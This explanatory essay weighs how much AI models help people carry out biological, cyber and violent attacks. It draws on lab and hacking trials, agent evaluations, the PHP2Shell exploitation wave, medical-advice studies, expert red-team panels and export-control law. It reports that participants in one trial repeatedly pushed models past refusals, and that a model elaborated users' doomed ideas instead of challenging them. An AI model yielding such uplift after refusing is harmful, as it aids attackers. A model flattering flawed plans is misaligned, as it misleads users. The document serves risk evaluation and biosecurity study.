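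Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, described a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory. This suggests that physical work limits what advice can achieve, even for people who can judge the advice, though the finding isn't evidence about novices, who have much more to learn from a model.

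After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only modest progress. Parry and colleagues report a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 7% figure may be too low, because the forecasters didn't yet know how many failures came from wrong advice that later models would correct. They may also have overcorrected after overestimating the models the first time.

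Only more laboratory trials can settle this, and they are slow. A researcher who helped run the eight-week trial published lessons from it with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out during the trial. METR therefore proposes large trials about every six months, alongside quicker written tests for each new model. The trials would show whether the written tests still predict anything about real work. This plan makes sense for a model that stays on a company's own computers, because the company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. It works much less well for a model that anyone can download, because the company can't take it back.

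According to METR, finding people who can organise such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions, and four organisers worked on it for more than a year. METR also warns against treating such trials as conclusive, because they measure a model together with its users' skill at using it, and both can improve after the trial ends. It advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good ones take months to build.

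Some newer human studies still test only planning, not laboratory work. In November 2026 Reflection AI described a small trial that compared plans by novices using its Beam model with plans by novices using Kimi K3, a competitor's model. One participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score, so that one person could have changed the result. Reflection AI says its wet-lab trials, which are for more capable models, are at an early stage.

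## Does quick feedback make the help more valuable?

A novice who joins the wrong pieces of DNA may not find out for days, and by then several other mistakes could explain the failure. A programmer who runs a faulty line of code often gets an error message within seconds and can paste it into a chatbot to ask for a correction. Adaptation may therefore be most valuable where users can spot a wrong suggestion immediately and correct it. If so, models could add much more in computing than they did in the laboratory trials.

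Quick feedback may not make a model's help more valuable, because it also helps people who have no model. Someone who can try again every minute may succeed by trial and error. Quick feedback makes the help more valuable only if people with a model gain more from it than people without one.

A direct test would vary both the speed of feedback and access to a model. Suppose volunteers write a program to sort holiday photos by date. Half see immediately whether it works and half find out the next day, and a random half of each group has a model. If the model raised the success rate from 30% to 40% with slow feedback and from 50% to 75% with quick feedback, the results would support the hypothesis. But if the slow-feedback results were the same and the model raised the success rate from 85% to 95% with quick feedback, the uplift would be 10 percentage points at either speed, which would count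 against the hypothesis. The available studies didn't vary the speed of feedback, so their evidence is less direct.

### A hacking trial with little uplift

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half had access to leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

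Participants attacked practice systems in "capture the flag" challenges, where they proved they had broken in by finding a hidden piece of text. The challenges covered networks, operating systems and software flaws. Three were complete attacks, which RAND had divided into a series of questions.

On the easiest attack, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. For participants with more technical skill, the difference was 5 points. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Few of the uplift estimates were statistically significant.

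Computers usually give quick feedback, so this is evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis. The evidence isn't strong, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. With 40 novices in each group, for example, a rise in the success rate from 30% to 48% would not have been statistically significant. A task that is too hard for almost everyone also can't show whether the model helped.

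The trial also ran with the models' safeguards on. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Even so, among participants who finished an attack, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed.

The timing of the help is more of a problem for the hypothesis. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than improving their work throughout. If the main benefit came from correcting mistakes quickly, it should have continued into the later questions, where there were more mistakes to correct. But the later questions may have been too hard for the models of 2025.

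A novice may also be unable to use the feedback. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, in which AI helped experienced teams more than weaker ones. RAND found the opposite, but the contest's organisers didn't assign AI at random, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways.

### Letting the model see the result

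In RAND's trial the models were chatbots, so participants had to relay information between the practice system and the conversation. A novice doing this may leave out the line of output that explains a failure. An AI agent can run commands and read the output itself, so it doesn't depend on the user to relay it.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models work in this way. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers' simple prompts required no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and they intervened only a little, when a process froze.

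We would expect this if the feedback matters and the chatbot's user was the bottleneck. But the agents also used newer models, which might have solved the challenges as chatbots too. Giving novices the same 2026 model as a chatbot and as an agent would separate the two explanations. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the practice system, so at least one of the times may be too short.

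In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models on longer attacks against two simulated networks, one needing 32 steps and the other 7. Each doubling of the computing power a model could use on the task improved its performance by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. Extra computing power lets an agent react to more results, but also lets it think longer before each attempt, so this finding doesn't isolate the value of feedback.

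### Programming an unfamiliar robot

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which feedback was quick but the online instructions conflicted. Eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The organisers randomly assigned four to a team with Claude and four to a team with only the internet.

There were several ways to connect a laptop to the robot, and some of the online information about them was wrong. The team without Claude believed an incorrect claim and gave up on the easiest method. It still had no connection by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. The team with Claude tried the methods more efficiently and avoided being misled.

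Both teams could see at once whether a connection had worked. But people can't tell from a failed connection which of several instructions was wrong, and someone who has ruled out the right method can spend hours on quick attempts that all fail. Claude's advantage here seems to have been in choosing what to try next.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long overall. It took longer to write a program to steer the robot, but its program showed live video, while the other team had to steer from still pictures.

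The Claude team also wasted time on a mistake that was easy to fix. Its program for tracking the robot's position worked, except that the coordinates were flipped. Instead of flipping them back, the team switched to a different method, which failed, and only later fixed the original. The team wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, and Anthropic thought some of it was a distraction. A model makes it easy to start something new when there is an error, but that isn't always the best response.

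Some mistakes are obvious at once but can't be undone. The Claude team told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser managed to grab the robot and switch it off.

Each condition had only one team, so we can't separate Claude's effect from differences between the people. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team with Claude was already skilled with it, while the other team had just lost a tool it was used to. That probably widened the gap between the teams, while the hint narrowed it.

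In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher connected the laptop and approved commands. The model took less than 10 minutes on average to complete four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361. Much of its code worked on the first attempt, so its speed came more from avoiding mistakes than from correcting them. Feedback may therefore become less important as models improve.

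Quick feedback is useful only to something that can perceive it and react in time. Fetching the ball gave the quickest feedback of any task, because the ball could be seen rolling off course, and people with a handheld controller learned to nudge it back after some practice. The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It could write a program that moved the robot behind the ball, but the program controlled the robot too poorly to bring the ball back.

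### Five rounds in a laboratory

Feedback is usually slower in biology, but some experiments take only a day or two. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to improve a standard method for copying DNA, using harmless material. In each round, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variations of one stage, scientists tested them, and the best results went into the prompt for the next round. After five rounds and 44 variations, the best one made that stage 2.6 times as efficient.

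The scientists improved another stage without such rounds. GPT-5 made 13 suggestions at once, and the best produced a 36-fold gain. Together, the two changes made the whole method 79 times as efficient.

The model contributed far more where it had no results to learn from. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the second stage may have had more room for improvement. A fairer test would have compared five rounds of feedback with 44 suggestions made all at once for the same stage.

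The feedback was also unreliable, because the scientists measured each variation only once during the rounds. When they retested the best eight, many had smaller effects, although the result for the eventual winner, from the fifth round, held up.

Suppose a baker tries ten changes to a recipe, none of which affects the loaf's height, and heights vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20%. On average, the tallest of the ten loaves will be about 31% taller than usual. A model given only this result will probably recommend more of the same change. If the baker made each version three times, the feedback would take longer but the model's advice would be better.

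OpenAI's experiment didn't measure uplift, because no scientists tried to improve the method without the model. It also didn't test whether a novice would have produced results good enough for the model to learn from, because professionals did the laboratory work.

### Tests without defenders

Many of the quickest results come from test environments, where a failed attempt has no consequences. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that success in such tests is not direct evidence of danger, because the risk also depends on how often attackers would use an ability and how much harm would follow. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it saves money, lets them reach more victims, requires less expertise or gets past defences, and a test of the model alone measures little of this.

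The main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could write such messages, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Another organisation's phishing count dropped suddenly after a provider of free web addresses closed, so the criminals probably needed web addresses more than they needed better writing.

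Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools. They also found in tests that models were only moderately accurate on realistic requests for help with hacking. RAND's 2026 work has superseded that result, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument about risk doesn't depend on it. Sperisen and colleagues largely agree with the argument and call for tests with active defenders, who may also have AI.

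Defenders can stop an attacker from correcting a mistake, for example by noticing a failed attempt and blocking the attacker. As an analogy, suppose a quiz show contestant needs one correct answer to win and has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly. With 20 questions, the chance of winning is 88%. If each wrong answer also has a 20% chance of ending the game, the chance of winning falls to 36%.

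Now suppose a model doubles the contestant's chance on each question to 20%:

| | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost nothing | 88% | 99% | 11 points |
| Wrong answers may end the game | 36% | 56% | 20 points |

A test without defenders will exaggerate how often attackers succeed, but it may understate how much a model adds. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, but in the example the model helps more when the contestant can't keep trying. The example assumes that the contestant learns nothing from wrong answers. If the model could use each wrong answer to improve the next one, repeated attempts would help its users more, and the hypothesis could still be right.

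### From a published flaw to a successful attack

In October 2026, attackers had the chance to use two newly published flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, found a way to exploit them. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The largest web hosts received fixes before the public release on 21 October.

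Technical details of the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, leaked before that release, according to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026). Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reported that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed, and Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to be much faster. But one researcher said his team had built a working attack in less than a day.

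SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses by 26 October. Another researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had deliberately made easy to break into. There were no public reports of mass exploitation. The security executive Denis Calderone said that many attempts, a working attack on one server and a mass attack that works on many servers are "three different things".

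The need for adaptation may partly explain the difference between them. OffSeq, a threat-tracking site, explained that attackers had to tailor the attack to each server's setup, which made mass attacks difficult. OffSeq gives only a short summary, but it fits the German agency's remark. Whittaker also credits the early fixes, so we can't attribute the lack of mass attacks to this difficulty alone.

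Attackers had more success where many machines were the same. On 30 October, Jones (2026) reported in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* that a group with suspected links to China, helped by AI, had combined the PHP flaws with another one to take full control of 25 firewall and management servers. Some of the servers had links to the US government. The same day, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that no site running WordPress, a popular program for building websites, had been compromised.

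OffSeq notes that such firewalls run identical software, so an attack adapted to one works on the others. For ordinary websites, an attacker has to adapt the attack again for each different setup. If models make this easy, the variety among websites will protect them less. The firewall attacks don't show that this has happened, because nobody has established what the group could have done without AI.

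Attacks on exposed firewalls were continuing on 26 November, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Attackers chain two flaws against exposed Palo Alto firewall management interfaces* (2026). A week later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle the question, because the alarm itself left attackers with fewer vulnerable servers to try. Organisations around the world rushed to respond, and Japanese banks and airlines took services offline.

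## Who gains most, and have attackers used such help?

RAND's hacking trial and the hacking contest gave different results on whether AI helps novices or skilled people more, but both results are plausible. Novices know less, so a model can add more. Getting good help also takes skill, however, because the user has to describe the situation, ask about the right thing and recognise a correct answer.

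### What a model knows and what a person gets from it

Medicine offers the clearest evidence of this difficulty. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having an everyday health problem. Each participant read a description of the symptoms, chose a level of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had written the ten descriptions and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or to join a comparison group that could use whatever they normally would at home.

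When the models got the descriptions directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so at most 34.5% of the time. The comparison group, which had no model, did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47% of those without one would. The groups chose the right level of care about equally often, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

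Bean and colleagues went through the conversations to find out where things went wrong. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, probably because users had left things out. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only 7 of those 16 users added more symptoms later. The participants had the whole description but didn't know which facts a doctor would want.

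People also passed over correct suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that people listed in the end, 39% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than random picks from the suggestions.

The users weren't always to blame. Two of them described nearly the same symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone without medical training who gets the second answer has little reason to doubt it.

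This result suggests that interactive help doesn't always beat static information. Most of the comparison group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. They did better than the people given interactive help, even though those pages weren't interactive. However, the health service writes for worried people with no medical training, and a novice attempting an obscure technical procedure is unlikely to find anything as clear.

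The experiment also took place in 2024, with models that are now very old. Participants earned £2.25 and weren't ill, so they had little reason to persist. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical tests but thought it unclear whether people using those models would also do better.

Testing this without human volunteers is hard. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model simulating the patients, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Their success on a particular description didn't predict how well people did on it. A company therefore can't rely on one model simulating a novice to measure how much another model helps real novices.

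### Why people with some training may gain most

Medical students gained much more from a model in a smaller trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. The 34 students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the 34 without one. On one case, 85% of the students with a model were right, and none of those without one were. Differences in medical training probably explain some of the contrast between the two medical trials, but maybe not all of it, because they also used different cases and required different kinds of answers.

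People with more training don't necessarily gain more from AI, since experts, like novices, can reject its correct answers. Bean and colleagues describe earlier studies in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one. In both cases, the AI alone did better than the experts using it, just as AI alone often did better than the novices who used it to answer biology questions.

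Suppose three bakers each have a dense loaf, and each relies completely on a model to find the cause. To fix the loaf, a baker has to mention the detail that matters, the model has to interpret it correctly, which it does 90% of the time, and the baker has to accept the answer and act on it properly. As with the steps of the wedding cake, the probabilities multiply. With invented figures for each baker, the results might be:

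| Baker | Mentions the detail | Acts on the answer | Success with the model | Success without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 40% | 50% | 18% | 5% | 13 points |
| Keen amateur | 75% | 75% | 51% | 20% | 31 points |
| Professional | 90% | 90% | 73% | 65% | 8 points |

The amateur gains most here because the beginner can't use much of the help and the professional doesn't need much of it. Other figures would change who gains most. If the model asked about the dough's height, so that the beginner supplied that detail 80% of the time, the beginner's success rate would double to 36% and the gain would equal the amateur's. Models that ask better questions should therefore help novices the most.

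### Trials with trained biologists

Half the participants in OpenAI's 2024 trial were experts, and the other half were students who had studied some biology. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. These results fit the idea that skilled people gain more from a model, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, tried to test people on something the internet did not yet explain. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Biologists with graduate training had to predict the consequences of releasing a hypothetical organism, shortly before other scientists published a long report on it. The ten who used a 2024 Claude model did not do significantly better or worse than those who searched the web, but the groups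 were very small.

Anthropic has since run larger gains through a harder exercise, in which biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write out a difficult virology procedure from start to finish. The procedure was already in the scientific literature, so the task was mainly to assemble and complete public information. Graders checked each answer for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic reported the following averages when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026:

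| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Critical errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best plan had two critical errors. Once the work began, a trained biologist might catch some errors that a novice would probably miss, but the trial didn't test this because it ended with the written plan.

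The model's five attempts on its own all scored at or above the middle of the range for biologists using it. The biologists' doctorates therefore seem to have added little on this task, which is unexpected if experts gain more because they can tell good advice from bad. However, the biologists were not specialists in this procedure, and five attempts are very few.

Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists question Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists independently concluded that "the model helps most where the user knows least". One cautioned that people may be worse at noticing mistakes outside their own field. If so, some of the apparent help was bad advice that the specialists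 didn't recognise.

The specialists also noticed that the model tended to give complicated solutions rather than simple ones, and to develop flawed ideas instead of challenging them. In a separate exercise with ten biologists, graders also saw the model work out the details of users' ideas that could never have succeeded. This fault should hurt novices most. They are more likely than experts to start with a hopeless idea, and may spend weeks on it because the plan looks thorough.

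### Faster plans that still don't work

Anthropic released its newest models on 9 November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations Anthropic has approved.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results of the latest expert exercises from the system card, the company's report on its tests of the new model. Participants had 16 hours, or about two working days. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In one exercise 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another.

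No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it misjudged which technical details mattered and how new an idea was, so the gain was mostly in speed. Even the estimates of time saved are opinions, and the people in the eight-week laboratory trial became less impressed with AI the longer they used it.

The top-rated report came from a team with specialist knowledge of the subject. We would expect this if the model's weakness is judgement, because a specialist can supply some of the judgement it lacks.

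Anthropic is worried about both beginners and capable teams. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. It had earlier written that Mythos 5, released in June, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards.

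### How much can a dozen experts tell us?

These conclusions depend on small groups. *The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic compared specialists in plant disease with general microbiologists on a crop-protection task. The comparison involved six teams in total, each with one biologist and one expert in using language models. With so few teams, one unusually able person could decide the result.

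Chance can also affect the result of a small expert panel. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had decided in advance that it would take the highest kind of risk seriously if at least a third of the specialists gave the top rating. If exactly a third of all qualified specialists would give that rating, a randomly chosen panel of 12 would still fall short of the threshold about 39% of the time. No specialist came close to giving Mythos Preview the top rating, so chance is unlikely to have changed that result, but it could easily change the result for a model nearer the threshold.

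Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but complains that the company doesn't make clear what result would have crossed it. He doubts that this method will give warning before somebody finds a way around the models' weaknesses. Other outside critics accepted the company's verdict on Mythos 5.1 but objected that it rested on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten specialists, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. They wanted an independent body to check the evidence, including the parts that Anthropic doesn't publish.

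I would expect larger panels to be difficult to assemble, because few people have the relevant knowledge.

### Should researchers worry more about experts or novices?

Most of the large trials have tested novices, and some people who work on biosecurity think this is a mistake. They argue that experts will benefit from better models before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can judge the replies. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, people with some expertise may have been getting dangerous help for years. They also point out that past attackers were often trained, like Aum Shinrikyo's specialists and the biodefence researcher who, the FBI concluded, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. On this view, the most worrying user is someone who can already do most of the work and is stuck on one part of it.

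The usual reply is that there are far more novices. A country of 300 million people might have 200,000 with doctorates in biology. If one person in a million in each group would kill on a huge scale given the means, there would be 300 such people in the general population and an average of 0.2 among the biologists, a ratio of 1,500 to 1.

With numbers like these, a tiny gain for novices could matter more than a large gain for experts. If a model raised the experts' chance of success from 10% to 20%, it would add 0.02 expected attacks (0.2 × 0.1). If it raised the novices' chance from zero to 0.01%, it would add 0.03 (300 × 0.0001). No laboratory trial could detect such a small change, so a trial that finds no uplift for novices can't show that novices are harmless.

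This calculation is weak because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to try, and to keep trying. Most of the 300 would never begin a long technical project. It also divides people into experts and novices, leaving out the many who have a science degree, a technical job or a few years of laboratory work. These people greatly outnumber the experts, and they may gain more from a model than either experts or novices. Amazon's study of planning is one of the few to have recruited them.

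Measuring how much models help experts gives better early warning of misuse risk, although novices could eventually account for more of the total risk. That warning is largely missing, because no published trial seems to have tested how much a model helps experienced scientists in a wet lab.

One difficulty is that experts vary so much that chance could easily make two small groups unequal. For example, one group could get more biologists with twenty years of practice, and the other more with three. One proposed solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and to vary the order, so that researchers can compare each expert's two results. This would work well for harmless procedures that take a few days, though the tasks would have to be equally hard, and the experts would have to avoid forgetting anything useful or learning anything new between the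 tasks.

### Ability, motive and patience

Amodei thinks that the same person has seldom had both the ability and the motive to cause mass deaths. A person who could cause a disaster with biology probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. He fears that a model will give the loner the expert's ability without the expert's reasons for restraint.

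Studies showing that many terrorists are fairly well educated seem to contradict the claim that able people are less likely to want to carry out attacks. Amodei replies that if an attack is difficult, everyone who succeeds at it must be able, even if able people are less likely to want to try. We therefore can't tell from such studies how many less able people would try an easier attack. The same point weakens the historical argument for concentrating research on experts, since past attackers didn't have today's models.

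Besides a lack of patience, the objection that Amodei considers the best includes three drawbacks of biological attacks. They could infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at chosen victims, and don't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have.

Patience matters especially for the kind of help examined here. Fitting a procedure to one's own equipment and finding out why it failed are slow and repetitive, and they are most useful to someone who keeps going after a failure. Models may shorten this work, as they did for people growing cells in the eight-week trial. But those participants reported about as much frustration as the people without AI, so there is little sign yet that a model makes the work easier to bear.

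Amodei doesn't want to rely on any of this, because some terrorists are patient, loners' motives can change for any reason or none, and even a very rare motive has to appear only once. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes possible, but he is more concerned about the total risk over several years. For instance, an event with a 2% chance of happening each year has an 18% chance of happening at least once in ten years.

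I find his answer convincing as a reason for precautions, but we can't tell from it how large the yearly chance is. If patience is rare among people who want to do harm, an uplift figure from paid volunteers who attended 39 laboratory sessions will overstate the danger from loners, though it may be about right for an organised group.

### Scientists whom Anthropic blocked

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped scientists from using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Gounder (2026) reports five cases in *Anthropic report*.

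Research that could support a weapon can also have a legitimate purpose, so these cases don't establish that anyone intended harm. They show that trained people bring risky work to language models, which supports the view that experts deserve more attention. But a company's monitoring probably picks up advanced research more easily than a beginner's vague questions, so the five cases are a poor guide to who uses the models most.

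### What is known about violent attacks

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that attackers had already used language models, though not in biology. Apart from cyberattacks, the first widely reported American case was in Las Vegas, where a serving special forces soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel on 1 January 2025 and died at the scene. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States of ChatGPT being used to help build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

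The soldier had years of military training, so he wasn't a typical novice. The police established that he used the chatbot, but they did not show that he would have failed, or done less damage, if he had used a search engine instead.

In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. They also accused a second man of supplying materials and experimenting with him beforehand. This alleged human help makes the AI's contribution even harder to isolate than in the Las Vegas case. The second man died in custody before trial, and no court examined how much the AI had contributed.

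The cases reported in 2026 are no clearer. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February, OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier over signs of violence, but had not told the police at the time. The case has less to do with uplift than with the serious question of when companies should warn the authorities, because a shooting doesn't require anyone to adapt a complicated procedure. The cases of the Indian suspect who consulted ChatGPT and the militants who reportedly asked a chatbot about motorcycles don't settle whether attackers have used this kind of help.

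In all of these cases, officials, companies or reporters have mostly described people looking things up. The sceptics' argument is strongest for this kind of help. As more people use chatbots for ordinary questions, investigators will also find chatbot use in more attackers' histories, even if the answers made no difference.

To show that a model made a difference, investigators would need a record of a conversation in which someone described a specific failure and received a correction, along with evidence that the correction worked where earlier attempts had not. They would also have to consider whether the person could have found the same correction elsewhere. No such record appears to be public. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the authorities would have good reason to keep it secret so that other attackers couldn't use it to solve the same problem.

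## How do laws and company rules treat tailored help built from public facts?

American law distinguished between facts and help with using them long before chatbots existed. An American company is allowed to send a foreign army a manual that is already in public libraries, but its engineers may need the government's permission to help the army apply the manual to the army's own equipment.

### Public information, controlled help

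The distinction between public information and help in using it comes from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules on exporting American military goods and know-how. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* exempts information in the public domain. But the rules also control "defense services", which *§ 120.32 Defense service* defines to include helping or training foreign persons to design, make, test, repair or use military items. Under *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services*, an American needs the State Department's approval to provide such a service even if "all the information relied upon" is in the public domain.

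Under US arms export rules, an American can send a foreign manufacturer published instructions for making a military item without government approval, but needs approval to help the manufacturer adapt those instructions to its own equipment.

When the State Department (2024) proposed a new definition, it explained that it mainly controls goods and services that provide "a critical military or intelligence advantage", and argued that some military assistance can destabilise a region as much as a shipment of weapons. The test therefore depends on what the recipient can do afterwards, not on where the facts came from. This is close to the idea of uplift, although the Department doesn't measure uplift.

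Some help is exempt from the rule, such as training in the basic operation of equipment the recipient obtained lawfully. But Brown University's *Defense Services* warns staff that the rule covers even public information if they use it to train or aid a foreign military unit.

### The exemption that never took effect

In 2011, the State Department called the definition in its own rule "overly broad" in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* and proposed to stop controlling most services that used only public information. It still wanted to control "integration", whatever information that involved. It explained that putting a radio into a ready-made slot in a military vehicle is only installation, while fitting a civilian engine to a destroyer is integration, because somebody has to work out how to change the ship. Integration in this sense is a kind of adaptation, so the Department meant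 to keep controlling this kind of adaptation even when it relied only on public facts.

Several companies and other commenters asked the State Department to confirm that a collection of public facts is still public. In its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013), the department agreed that using public information would not be a defense service under the new wording. But it added that people can rarely combine public data for use on a military item without drawing on private information or "creating a data set that itself is not in the public domain". It offered no evidence for this. If it is right, the sceptics' argument about AI is incomplete, because the combination of facts that somebody needs may not be public even when each fact is.

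Steptoe's *DDTC, BIS Propose New Rules on Defense Services* describes a different approach, proposed in 2015, that depended on whether the helper knew controlled technical data about the item, even if they didn't use it. This makes sense for a person, since an engineer can't forget what they know when giving advice. It would be hard to apply to a language model, because even its developer can't easily tell which documents shaped an answer.

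None of these proposals had replaced the old definition by June 2026. The 2024 proposal would have stated explicitly that assistance includes "training or consulting". The Department also said that the control covers giving foreign persons the means to carry out training themselves. A language model could fit that description, but no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answer can be a defense service. Even if it can, the rule would miss many of the people biosecurity researchers worry about, because it doesn't cover help that one American gives another.

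### Finding out why a rocket failed

Export officials have also treated troubleshooting as help that they need to control. Two Chinese rockets carrying commercial satellites failed in 1995 and 1996. The State Department (2003) said that Hughes Electronics and Boeing Satellite Systems had provided unauthorised assistance despite repeated warnings not to take part in investigations of launch failures. The companies settled 123 charges for $32 million, SpaceNews reported, although some charges concerned other satellite work.

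The case shows why the sceptics' test would be a poor guide here. China had built the rockets and had its own documents about them, but American officials still thought that help explaining a failure could improve the next rocket. The case isn't evidence about public facts, though, because the engineers may have drawn on private knowledge.

### When harmless items make a secret

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of items that are each unclassified. Under Section 1.7, the compilation must reveal an association or relationship that the separate items don't reveal, and that relationship must itself meet the usual standard for classification, which includes a risk of damage to national security.

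Similarly, a cake order, a restaurant booking and a list of friends who are free on Saturday may each reveal nothing about a surprise party, but somebody who sees all three will guess that one is planned.

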